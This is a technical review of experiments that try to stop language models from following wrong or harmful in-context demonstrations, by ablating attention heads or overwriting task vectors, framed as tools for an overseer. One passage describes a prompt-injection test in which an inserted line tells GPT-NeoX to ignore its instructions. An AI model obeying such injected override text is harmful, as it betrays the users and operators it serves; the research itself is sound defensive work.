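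With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 percentage points lower with permuted labels than with correct ones. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 points when half the labels were correct and half permuted. On tasks with more than two labels, as demonstrations were added, GPT-J's tendency to choose the specific wrong label assigned by the permutation roughly doubled. So the model was imitating the demonstrations and was not just confused by them.

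Halawi and colleagues used the logit lens to find where the imitation begins. This method applies the model's final decoding step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. In early layers, accuracy was about the same with correct and wrong labels. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets, after which accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. Given wrong labels, GPT-J did better on all but one dataset when it stopped after 16 of its 28 layers than when it ran to the end. The ten other models in the study, including Llama 2 7B and three instruction-tuned models, also did better when they stopped early.

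### Zeroing all the late heads

The team suspected the attention heads in the late layers. A head can respond to whether a demonstration is correct only if an earlier layer has represented that information, and the layer results suggested that the model does so around the point of divergence. The team set every head after a chosen layer to zero and left unchanged the blocks that process each position separately. The table shows average calibrated accuracy and the gap computed from the two accuracies.

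| Model and intervention | Wrong labels | Correct labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unmodified | 37.42% | 65.54% | 28.12 |
| GPT-J, heads after layer 16 zeroed | 47.58% | 64.46% | 16.88 |
| GPT2-XL, unmodified | 41.97% | 54.19% | 12.22 |
| GPT2-XL, heads after layer 30 zeroed | 46.09% | 54.09% | 8.00 |
| GPT-NeoX, unmodified | 45.19% | 61.68% | 16.49 |
| GPT-NeoX, heads after layer 32 zeroed | 44.44% | 60.86% | 16.42 |

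For GPT-J, the ablation reduced the gap by 11.24 points, or 40%, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by 1.08 points. That drop is smaller than the standard error of about 1.4 points. Zeroing the position-wise blocks in the same layers left accuracy with wrong labels at 37.97%, so the effect comes mainly from the heads.

The accuracy with correct labels is essential to interpreting this result. A model that follows wrong labels on a two-label task can score below 50%. An ablation that left it guessing at random would raise that score to 50%, which could look like a success if only the prompts with wrong labels were tested. GPT-J still scored 64.46% with correct labels, so it was clearly not just guessing.

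The same step didn't help in GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. Its accuracy dropped slightly with both kinds of labels, and the gap stayed the same. The ablation may have started too late. In the instruction-tuned version of GPT-NeoX, accuracies diverge between layers 10 and 13. If the original model is similar, the wrong labels had about 20 layers to take effect before the ablation began, compared with two or three in GPT-J. Halawi and colleagues don't test this explanation, and wrong labels may instead work differently in the larger model.

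GPT-J also lost surprisingly little. The ablation removed all 16 heads in each of 12 layers, or 192 of its 448 heads, and the model would probably no longer write normal text. Calibrated accuracy would not reveal this, because it compares the probability of each label with that label's own median, so a model can score well even if it no longer ranks any label first. The 1.08 points are therefore the loss in ability to tell the classes apart, and other losses could be much larger.

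### Five heads that copy labels

Halawi and colleagues then searched the late layers for what they call false induction heads. On seeing a new input, such a head attends to the labels of earlier inputs from the same class and makes those labels more likely, even when they are wrong. They searched with a toy dataset in which the model sorts objects into plants or vegetables, sports, and animals. With permuted labels, a short prompt might be:

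> tomato: sport, hockey: animal, horse: plant/vegetable, beet:

A false induction head would attend to "sport" here, because that label follows another vegetable. The prefix-matching score measures this as

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\, c(x_i) = c(x)} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{i:\, c(x_i) \neq c(x)} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$$

where $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ is the attention that head $h$ pays to label $y_i$ when the query is $x$, $c$ is the true class of an input, and $L$ is the number of labels. Suppose that a head gives 0.6 of its attention to "sport" and 0.1 to each of the other two labels. Its score is 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5. A head that gives 0.3 to each of the three labels scores 0.3 − 0.6/2 = 0, since it attends to labels but ignores the class. (The induction score on random tokens also goes by the name of prefix matching, but it looks for an identical token and not for an input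 of the same class.)

They set the outputs of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of all its heads, to zero. A separate check confirmed that these heads promote the labels they attend to. On the toy dataset, the five heads raised the score of the wrong label by an average of 6.5 more than that of the correct label, compared with −0.04 for 100 random sets of five heads.

Removing the five heads closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels across the 14 datasets, and lowered accuracy with correct labels by about 1.3 points. Removing five random heads barely narrowed the gap. The researchers chose the five heads using only the toy dataset, so the result also shows that the same few heads copy labels in quite different tasks. Removing them closed about as much of the gap as removing all 192 late heads, so the search for them seems worthwhile,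 but roughly 60% of the gap remained.

| Wrong labels in the prompt | Average change in gap, five chosen heads removed | Average change in accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| All permuted | 39% narrower | −1.3 points |
| Half permuted | 15% narrower | −2.4 points |
| Random | 31% narrower | −1.6 points |

The averages hide failures on some datasets. When half the labels were permuted, removing the five heads widened the gap by 19.7% on SICK, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, and by 5.2% on Ethos, a hate speech dataset. With random labels, it widened the gap on Ethos by 1.2%. These percentages can be unstable because a small change can look large on datasets where the gap is small. On MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, removing randomly chosen heads widened the gap by 38% with half the labels permuted and narrowed it by 47% with random labels. The average over 14 datasets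 is more trustworthy than the result on any single one, but anyone relying on this ablation for a particular task would have to test it on that task.

Halawi and colleagues give two possible reasons why the gap did not close completely. They may have missed some of the responsible components. This explanation has some support, because the gains on the toy dataset grew as they removed 15, 35 and 75 heads. Zero ablation may also have done damage itself, so they suggest replacing the outputs with averages instead of zeros.

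GPT-J dates from 2021 and is tiny by current standards, so the experiment is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what is possible. But it introduced a test that later work on blocking can reuse, which is to apply the same intervention to matched prompts with right and wrong demonstrations and report both accuracies.

### One bad demonstration among good ones

Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied a less extreme case than a prompt in which every demonstration is wrong. They corrupted one demonstration and left the others correct. In one task, the model has to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, and one example uses multiplication where the others use addition. In the other task, the examples translate invented words into real ones. Without demonstrations, the models do no better than chance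 on either task, so they can't rely on prior knowledge of the right answer.

The experiments used two Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models. The one corrupted demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58, and the harm persisted when seven correct demonstrations accompanied it. When the corruption made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer followed the corrupted operation 81% of the time.

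Jiao and colleagues looked for two groups of heads. "Vulnerability heads" pay a lot of attention to one demonstration and change their output a lot when it is corrupted. Most are in early to middle layers. "Susceptible heads" lose the most preference for the correct rule over the corrupted one, and are mostly in late layers. They masked 5, 8 or 10 heads from one group at a time. The table shows each model's largest relative improvement in performance on the arithmetic task with one corrupted demonstration.

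| Model | Best result with vulnerability heads masked | Best result with susceptible heads masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | +8.5% | +10.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.9% | +1.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +11.1% | +4.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4.6% | +2.0% |

An 11% relative gain would take a model from 50% to about 55.6%, so even the best result is modest. In both families, the larger model gained less. Masking random heads lowered performance in every case, by 0.4% to 4.9%, so the gains probably don't come from masking itself.

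Some of these heads seem to matter for tasks other than the one used to find them. In Qwen3-4B, the two tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads. Masking the top ten heads from the invented-word task improved arithmetic performance by 3.8% on average across models. This is encouraging for blocking harmful tasks, since nobody would know them in advance, but the gain is small.

### Removing function-vector heads

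The largest study of head removal in this area, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, was designed to explain in-context learning, not to block any part of it. It covers 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The researchers ranked each model's heads by function-vector score and by induction score, then used mean ablation to remove between 1% and 20% of heads from the top of each ranking.

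Of the 37 tasks on which they could score heads, they used 26 to compute the function-vector scores for ranking and held back 11 for testing. They added eight new tasks to those 11, for a total of 19 evaluation tasks, with 100 prompts per task and ten demonstrations per prompt.

In all 12 models, removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy on the evaluation tasks more than removing induction heads did, and the difference was greater in larger models. Removing induction heads also lowered accuracy more than removing random heads did, but the two effects converged as more heads were removed.

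The curves may have converged because the two lists increasingly contained the same heads. The top 2% of each ranking had no heads in common in seven models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and the top induction heads were similarly high for function-vector score. Across the Pythia training checkpoints, many heads began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, which may explain the correlation.

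So the researchers repeated the ablation with exclusion. When they removed induction heads, they spared any head in the top 2% by function-vector score, and when they removed function-vector heads, they spared the top 2% by induction score. For example, to remove 50 induction heads from a model with 1,000 heads, they would go down the induction ranking, skipping any of the 20 heads with the highest function-vector scores, until they had 50.

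With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did substantial damage. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had similar effects, so conclusions from very small models may not hold for larger ones.

The most worrying result for blocking is that removing heads found on one set of tasks damaged performance on others. If a harmful task depends on these heads, removing them would probably reduce the model's performance on it, but would also reduce performance on harmless tasks that the person choosing the heads had never looked at.

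### The disagreement over induction heads

Crosbie and Shutova, however, found that induction heads are essential. They scored heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by their attention on a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times, then used mean ablation to remove the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

Their main tasks ask the model to recognize an abstract pattern. In one, the model has to distinguish sequences such as "Q A Q A" from random letters. In another, it has to distinguish fruit-animal pairs from furniture-profession pairs. The labels are the meaningless words "Foo" and "Bar", and the four-class versions add two more. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations for two-label tasks and 20 for four-label tasks.

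| Model and task | Unmodified | Top 1% of induction heads removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3% | 59.7% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 40.8% | 71.4% |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1% | 73.4% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
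| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, two labels | 95.6% | 90.0% | 89.1% | 96.3% |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs, four labels | 77.3% | 67.9% | 41.3% | 73.1% |

Removing 3% of heads lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the repeated letters to the level of guessing. On ordinary classification tasks, Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten demonstrations improve accuracy over none. Removing 1% of induction heads in Llama-3-8B cut this benefit by 64% when the task was to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, compared with 12% for random heads. On film-review sentiment, removing the induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model did slightly worse with demonstrations than without them.

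*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* offers three explanations for why its findings differ from earlier work. First, Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and induction heads matter more for that measure in all but the smallest models. Second, earlier studies ignored the correlation between the two scores. Third, some of them used only small models.

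Two of these can't explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who measured accuracy on tasks and used models larger than nearly all of the 12. The remaining explanation is the correlation. Crosbie and Shutova did not spare heads with high function-vector scores, so losing those heads may account for some of the damage. Without the exclusion control, both studies found that removing induction heads hurts more than removing random ones.

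This probably doesn't account for all of it, though. The top 1% in Llama-3-8B is only about ten heads. If the overlap is as small as in the other 12 models, perhaps one or two of the ten are also among the top function-vector heads, and those would have to cause most of a 32-point drop. A difference in the tasks seems at least as likely an explanation. With "Foo" and "Bar", the model can find the right answer by copying the label of a similar example, which doesn't work for many of the tasks in Todd and colleagues' collection, such as antonyms and translation. Running the exclusion control on the "Foo" and "Bar" tasks could settle the matter.

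Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, attention knockout, which leaves the heads in place but stops each token from attending to tokens that directly followed earlier similar ones, such as the labels after earlier colons. For the top 3% of heads in Llama-3-8B, this lowered accuracy on repeated letters to 58.7%, close to the 51.5% from removing the heads entirely. In InternLM2-20B, knockout lowered accuracy more than removal did (61.2% compared with 72.5%), possibly because a blocked head still attends to other tokens and may add misleading information. The result shows that these heads' contribution depends on attending to the blocked tokens. It doesn't show whether the heads copy labels or convey the task, because function-vector heads also attend mainly to the demonstrations' answers.

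### Recognizing the labels and learning the mapping

A model can pick up two things from classification examples. From reviews marked "positive" and "negative", it can pick up that the answer should be one of those two words, and which reviews go with which word. Researchers call the first task recognition and the second task learning. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, define a score for each and use the scores to find separate groups of heads.

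Every word in the vocabulary has an output vector, and a head raises the score of a word by adding something that points along that vector. The vectors of the candidate labels together span a subspace. The task-recognition score is the length of the part of a head's output that lies in this subspace:

$$\text{TR} = \lVert \text{Proj}_{\mathbb{Y}}\, a_{\ell j} \rVert$$

where $\mathbb{Y}$ is the set of labels. The task-learning score is how far the head favours the correct label $y^*$ over the others on average, divided by the task-recognition score:

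$$\text{TL} = \frac{\text{mean}_{y' \neq y^*}\; a_{\ell j} \cdot (w_{y^*} - w_{y'})}{\text{TR}}$$

where $w_y$ is the output vector of label $y$.

In an invented example, two labels have perpendicular output vectors of length 1, and one head adds 3 in the direction of each. Its task-recognition score is √(9 + 9), or about 4.2, but its task-learning score is 0 because it doesn't distinguish between the labels. A second head adds 2 in the direction of the correct label and −1 in the direction of the other. Its task-recognition score is √(4 + 1), or about 2.2, and its task-learning score is 3/√5, or about 1.3. Removing the first head should make the model less likely to answer with a label at all, while removing the second should make it less likely to choose the right one.

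Yang and colleagues computed both scores in six models from the Llama 3, Qwen and Yi families, with 3 to 34 billion parameters. In Llama3-8B, the top 10% of induction heads ranked on average within about the top 20% for task recognition, but only around the middle for task learning. According to the paper, ablations and changed demonstrations confirm that task-recognition heads and task-learning heads control the two components separately.

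When the labels are flipped, the set of labels stays the same and only the mapping is wrong. Restoring the right answers would therefore mean removing the heads that carry the flipped mapping and keeping the ones that make the model answer with a label. Halawi and colleagues' score requires a head to be sensitive to the class of the input, so it comes closer than the induction score to picking out heads that carry a mapping. A list of ordinary induction heads would probably include many that only promote both labels, and removing those should make the model worse at the task whether the demonstrations are right or wrong.

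### Why one removal was cheap and the other costly

Removing the copying heads does little harm to GPT-J, probably for several reasons. One is that the model can fall back on its pretraining, which already lets it recognize to some extent whether a review is positive and relate that to the words "positive" and "negative". An experiment by Halawi and colleagues supports this. They replaced the two labels for film reviews with "A" and "B" and gave the model incorrect demonstrations. Stopping GPT-J early then no longer gave better accuracy than chance, since only the demonstrations show which letter means "positive".

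In the function-vector experiments, the model's prior knowledge can't replace the demonstrations. After "empty →", a model might give an antonym, a French translation or a word in capitals, and only the earlier pairs indicate which. Without the heads that convey the task, knowing antonyms doesn't help. Crosbie and Shutova's results with the labels "Foo" and "Bar" fit this too. Removing heads that attend to earlier labels greatly reduced performance, because the labels had no meaning outside the prompt.

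The selection methods also differ. Halawi and colleagues chose heads that attend to labels of the same class on prompts with wrong labels. Heads with high function-vector scores help produce right answers on many tasks, so removing them should lower accuracy. Halawi and colleagues also removed 1% of heads, while the function-vector experiments removed up to 20%.

Finally, the two studies used measures that detect different kinds of damage. In the function-vector study, a model has to produce the correct output, whereas calibrated accuracy only requires it to rank the inputs correctly and so can miss a loss of task recognition. If the five heads in GPT-J also helped the model to answer with a label at all, removing them may have done more damage than the reported 1.3-point drop shows. Neither study removed both kinds of heads from the same model and graded the results in the same way, so we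 can't tell how much each of these causes contributes.

If the fallback explanation is right, removing copying heads impairs some harmless tasks more than others. A user who gives examples with ordinary sentiment labels would notice little difference. A user who teaches the model a private code, such as "Foo" for urgent messages and "Bar" for the rest, could lose most of the benefit of the examples. A test of collateral damage that includes only familiar labels would not detect this loss.

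### From wrong labels to harmful advice

None of the ablation experiments above used demonstrations of harmful behaviour. The closest are those on hate speech datasets, where permuted labels mark hateful posts as acceptable, but the model still only chooses between labels. Halawi and colleagues also ran a preliminary analysis of prompt injection, using an inserted line that told GPT-NeoX to ignore its instructions and output "NONE". The model was more accurate when stopped at layer 20 than when run to the end. They removed no heads in that analysis, so it shows only that some late layers contribute to following the inserted line.

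Label-copying heads may not matter much for reckless financial advice. Such a head finds an earlier input of the same class and promotes the label that follows it. A demonstration of reckless advice has no label to copy, and a reckless answer about an inheritance may share few words with one about a college fund. The answers share something more abstract, which function-vector heads seem better suited to carry, but removing those heads does the most damage to harmless tasks.

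When the answer is long, ablation has one advantage over a single edit at the last prompt token, because an experimenter can keep a head switched off for every token the model generates.

The fallback might also be favourable. A model with safety training normally gives careful advice when the prompt contains no examples, and removing the influence of the demonstrations could restore that behaviour, much as GPT-J went back to its own criteria for a positive review. But the model may also rely on attention heads to detect dangerous requests, and an ablation that removed some of those heads could make its advice worse. None of the tests with wrong labels could detect this harm.

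## Overwriting the demonstrated task with another

Overwriting gives the model another task, whereas ablation leaves it to rely on whatever was not removed. An overseer (anyone who runs the model and can edit its activations) replaces the state that encodes task A with one saved from a prompt for task B. The demonstrations of task A stay in the prompt, and every attention head still works.

### Saving a task and inserting it

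In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023), Hendel, Geva and Globerson propose that in-context learning happens in two stages. Up to some layer $L$, the model condenses the demonstrations $S$ into a vector $\theta(S)$, the task vector. The later layers then apply this vector to the query $x$ without going back to the demonstrations:

$$T([S, x]) = f(x;\, \theta(S))$$

Here $T([S, x])$ is the model's answer to the full prompt, and $f$ stands for the later layers. If this is right, replacing $\theta$ should change the task without changing the query.

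Suppose the prompt teaches the model to give the next letter of the alphabet, as in "a → b, k → l, f →", but the overseer wants capital letters instead.

1. Write a prompt that demonstrates task B and ends with a dummy query, such as "a → A, k → K, r → R, m →".
2. Run the model on this prompt and save the residual-stream state at the final arrow after layer $L$. This is $\theta_B$.
3. Run the model on the original prompt, and at layer $L$ replace the state at the final arrow with $\theta_B$.
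4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and read the next token. It should now be "F" instead of "g".

The dummy query matters because the saved state can contain more than the task. If the overseer used "f" as the query in step 1, the state might already contain the answer "F", and inserting the state would only copy that answer into another prompt. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query to keep it out of the saved state, but this worked poorly.

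They choose $L$ by trial. For each layer, they insert the saved state into a prompt that contains only a query and an arrow, and measure accuracy on a development set, which is a set of examples kept apart from the final test. They then keep the best layer:

$$L^* = \arg\max_L \; \text{acc}(L)$$

*Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) follows the same procedure and measures each accuracy on 100 new queries. Hendel and colleagues tested seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, and all of them did best at a similar intermediate layer. This is probably because an early state doesn't yet contain the task information from the demonstrations, and a late one, like a late function vector, leaves too few layers to apply it.

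Across 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, inserting the task vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models had with demonstrations. Without demonstrations or a vector, accuracy was 10% to 20%. The task vectors worked far better than the average state that Todd and colleagues added to GPT-J. Replacing the state may work better than adding to it, but the two studies also used different tasks and ways of choosing the layer.

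### When the inserted state contradicts the prompt

Those tests leave out the demonstrations, so nothing in the prompt conflicts with the inserted vector. When the goal is to block a harmful task, the demonstrations are still in the prompt, and the layers after $L$ can attend to them. Hendel and colleagues therefore ran a second test with pairs of tasks that accept the same inputs but require different outputs. They demonstrated task A in the prompt and inserted the vector for task B.

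The table shows their results. The last column, from a separate measurement, gives the accuracy of their three LLaMA models on task B with neither demonstrations nor a vector.

| Task A, in the prompt | Task B, inserted | Accuracy on A, nothing inserted | Accuracy on B, vector inserted | LLaMA accuracy on B, query alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | Capital letter | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
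| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.77 to 0.96 |
| Past tense | "-ing" form | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The results for capital letters and "-ing" forms are good evidence that an inserted vector can override the examples in the prompt. The LLaMA models never produced these answers from the query alone, and the examples demonstrated a different task, so the answers almost certainly came from the vector.

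The list result is harder to interpret. When prompted with only a list and an arrow, the LLaMA models usually output the first item anyway, so the inserted state might have removed task A without supplying task B. That would be enough for blocking. The accuracy of 0.78 also suggests that the demonstrations kept some influence, because six of the seven models scored at least 0.96 with this vector when the prompt had no demonstrations. But the seventh, GPT-J, scored 0.74, and Hendel and colleagues don't name the model they used for the conflicting tasks.

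A more serious gap for blocking is that the reported results include how often the model performed task B, but not how often it still performed task A. Suppose that the list is "c, f, k", and that the correct answer is "c" for task B and "k" for task A. When the model fails to answer "c", it might answer "k", which means task A survived, or something unrelated. The consequences of these two failures would be very different if task A were giving reckless financial advice. With a success rate of 77% on task B, the harmful task could survive in anywhere from 0% to 23% of cases.

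The choice of layer may also need to change. Hendel and colleagues choose $L$ using prompts without demonstrations, so their choice doesn't account for whether later layers could pick up the task again. An overseer should probably choose $L$ using conflicting prompts, and count both the answers that fit task A and those that fit task B.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes a similar test on a transformer that predicts sequences with hidden transition rules. When the inserted task vector and the context implied different rules, the model's predictions followed the vector's rule. So the result isn't limited to tasks involving letters and verbs, though these sequences are even less like harmful advice. All of these tests use simple, harmless tasks with one-token answers.

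### Tasks that don't fit in one vector

*One Task Vector is not Enough* (Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina, 2026) tests how far the method extends, using 3,096 tasks built from a public set of instructions and ranging from classification to rewriting text in a given style. For each trial, Tikhonov and colleagues extracted a vector from a prompt with six examples and a dummy query, then inserted it into a prompt with only a new query. A language model graded the answers from 0 to 10 for format and for correctness, and its grades agreed well with a human's on 50 answers.

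The best layer was again intermediate, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen-3-8B. But the results were much weaker than on the simple tasks. Even at Llama's best layer, the average correctness grade was below 3. Format grades were consistently higher than correctness grades, so the models often gave the right kind of answer with the wrong content.

The vectors worked well on one-step tasks. With a translation vector, Llama turned a whole English sentence into French, and with a different vector it changed "It's crucial to save water" to "Save water". The vectors failed on tasks with several parts. When asked to sort a banana, a pen and a shark by type, the model only listed the three words in different orders, although it could do the task with ordinary demonstrations.

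Tikhonov and colleagues looked for the reason with a task that turns car advertisements into structured records, such as {"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}. They compared inserting a single vector at the arrow with inserting a new vector at each step of the answer. In the step-by-step version, they took each vector from the matching position in the last demonstration's answer. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 advertisements.

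| Next token | Nothing inserted | One vector at the arrow | New state at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word "color" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| The colour itself | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.61 |
| The word "city" | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| The city itself | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The word "model" | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| The model itself | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

The single vector barely helped with these later tokens, while the new states helped at every step. The model seems to build the information it needs for each part of the answer just before writing that part, so a state saved at the arrow doesn't contain it.

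This is a problem for anyone who wants to block harmful advice with one edit, since a paragraph of advice also has many parts. One vector can sometimes be enough for a long answer, as in the French translation. But the text itself probably helps there, because a model that has begun an answer in French will tend to continue in French.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* approaches the limits of a single vector through theory. Its main conjecture is that an inserted task vector acts like one demonstration, made by blending all the original ones. In a simplified transformer, a blended demonstration with input $\bar{x}$ and output $\bar{y}$ leads the model to estimate the task as the matrix

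$$W = \bar{y}\,\bar{x}^\top$$

and to answer a query $x$ with $Wx$. This matrix has rank one, which means that every answer is some multiple of the same vector $\bar{y}$.

Such a matrix can't swap most pairs of items. Suppose the task requires $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Since all outputs lie along one line, $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Then $Wy = cWx = c^2x$, which equals $x$ only if $c$ is 1 or −1. One vector can therefore express copying ($y = x$) or negation ($y = -x$), but no other swap.

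The paper tested this prediction on Llama-7B with two-way tasks, such as changing lowercase letters to uppercase and vice versa in the same prompt.

| Two-way task | Accuracy with ten demonstrations | Accuracy with a task vector |
|---|---|---|
| Small and capital letters | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Present tense and "-ing" form | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Singular and plural | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| English and Italian | 0.70 | 0.47 |
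| Antonyms | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Copying | 1.00 | 0.98 |

On the letter task, a vector for either direction alone scored at least 0.91, so the difficulty comes from combining the two. A vector still works for copying, as the theory predicts. It also mostly works for antonyms, which is consistent with the theory if the model represents opposites roughly as negations. The experiments are more convincing than the proof, because the proof assumes a much simpler form of attention than real models have, and the later layers of a real model could in principle get around the limit.

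Inserting a different vector at every arrow in the prompt, including those in the demonstrations, helped only a little. With four demonstrations, Llama-13B's accuracy on two-way tasks was 67.2% with nothing inserted, 70.4% with one vector and 72.5% with a vector at every arrow. The vectors encoded the same task that the demonstrations showed. With harmful demonstrations, overwriting every arrow might have a larger effect, because it would also change some of the states that the final position attends to.

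The limit on two-way tasks could matter for safety. An overseer might want to insert a task such as "refuse dangerous requests and answer the others", where the right behaviour also depends on the kind of input. The proof doesn't cover this case. One vector may still be enough, because a model with safety training can already tell many dangerous requests from safe ones, but successes with capital letters aren't sufficient grounds to assume so.

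### The same method on other models

Hendel and colleagues found a similar pattern in every model they tried, but those models came from only three families. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested task vectors and two other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks included antonyms, capital cities and translation. The table shows how often a task vector, inserted into a prompt without demonstrations, reached a given fraction of the same model's accuracy with five demonstrations.

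| Fraction of five-example accuracy | Share of model-task pairs that reached it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 75% | 54% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 100% | 16% |

These figures are optimistic, because Da Silva and colleagues tried every layer and counted only the best one. The best layer varied widely between models and tasks, and accuracy averaged over layers was much lower. In some models, the intervention had no effect at any layer. An overseer who finds a good layer for one model can't assume that it will work in another model, or even for another task in the same model.

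Size seems to help, since task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters. But they did worse in models with post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and behave safely. That is a problem for blocking, because deployed models nearly always have post-training. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' architecture and training but found no clear pattern.

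Inserting a task vector is also less accurate than giving demonstrations on ordinary classification. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026) compared methods on eight datasets, including film reviews, news topics and hate speech, in five Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 63.5% without demonstrations, 70.8% with Hendel and colleagues' method and 82.7% with demonstrations. The inserted vector recovered about 38% of the accuracy that demonstrations added, and 35% to 43% in the other four models.

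Part of the difficulty may be that a saved state is the same for every query. Kwon and colleagues tested this by adding vectors after the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A fixed vector gave 55.7% accuracy, worse than adding nothing, while a vector computed from each query with a linear formula gave 75.2%. The comparison exaggerates the weakness of fixed vectors, because the model has no layers left at that point to combine the vector with the query. If the vector is inserted halfway through the model, later layers can combine the two.

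Neither study tested the inserted vector on prompts that demonstrate another task. A vector that fails to induce a task in an empty prompt seems unlikely to induce it when the prompt contains 16 examples of a different one. It could still disrupt the demonstrated task, but only a test on such prompts would show whether it does.

### Training a model to put the task in a known place

A developer might avoid the search for a layer by deciding during training where the task vector should form. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, proposed a way to do this and tried it on small transformers that they trained from scratch. They add a second term to the usual training loss:

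$$\text{loss} = \ell\big(M(S, x),\, y\big) + \ell\big(M(x';\, \tau),\, y'\big)$$

The first term penalizes the model $M$ for wrong answers when it sees the demonstrations $S$ and a query $x$. The second penalizes wrong answers when the prompt contains only a new query $x'$. For this term, the training procedure takes the state $\tau$ from a chosen layer while the model reads the demonstrations, then inserts it at the same layer in the new prompt. The model can reduce the second penalty only by putting enough information about the task into $\tau$.

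The experiments used artificial tasks, such as inferring a linear function from pairs of numbers. In an ordinary eight-layer model, inserting a state from the best layer worked hardly better than guessing. In a model trained with the extra loss, it worked nearly as well as giving the demonstrations, provided the chosen layer wasn't one of the earliest. In-context learning itself worked about as well as it did without the loss. The models trained with the loss also coped better with wrong labels and with prompts that switched to another task partway through.

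This is encouraging for overseers, who would know where to look and what to replace. But the extra loss only rewards a state that is sufficient for performing the task. It doesn't penalize the model for also using another route, such as attending to the demonstrations again in later layers. If the model does this, overwriting the known state could leave the harmful task partly intact. A developer who wanted overwriting to work reliably could add a third loss term that rewards the answers for task B when the vector for B is inserted into prompts that demonstrate task A. It is unclear whether this would work in a large language model, and how much it would reduce general ability.

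The extra loss improves performance with wrong labels, which might also help a little with blocking. In one experiment, 4 of the 32 labels were random, and the model with the extra loss was more likely to ignore them. It might similarly ignore a few harmful examples among many good ones. But all 16 examples in Afonin and colleagues' prompts were harmful, so a model that follows the majority would follow them.

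### What an overseer would insert

The conflicting-task experiments had an obvious replacement task, task B. When the demonstrations are harmful, the overseer has to choose what the model should do instead, and that choice affects how much of the answer one edit can control.

An edit at the last prompt token has some lasting effect, because the layers above $L$ compute from the inserted state and later tokens can attend to the results. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026), replacing a single state substantially changed the text that Llama 3.1 8B generated afterwards. But later tokens can also attend to the harmful demonstrations, so the answer could start well and then return to following them.

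When the answer would otherwise be long, a refusal is the safest task to insert because it makes the answer short. The overseer would build the vector from demonstrations in which the model declines requests. Once the model has written "I can't help with that", it is likely to finish the refusal within a few tokens, which leaves little room for the harmful task to return, so one insertion might be enough. The drawback is that the model also refuses the user's legitimate request, if there is one. For example, someone who asks how to save for a child's education after a series of reckless examples would get no useful answer.

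The overseer could instead insert a harmless default, such as an average state from ordinary questions without demonstrations, to restore the answer the model would have given without them. This would steer the model less strongly than inserting a refusal, since it doesn't favour any particular opening. The demonstrations also remain available at every step, so for a paragraph of advice the overseer would probably have to repeat the insertion at each token. An average state would also lack details of the user's question, which the later layers would have to recover from the prompt.

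A state from the same question without the demonstrations would keep those details. But to get that state, the overseer has to identify the demonstrations, remove them and run the model again, and could then use the answer from the second run. Overwriting activations makes sense only if it requires less work than this or succeeds when the harmful demonstrations are hard to separate from the rest of the prompt.

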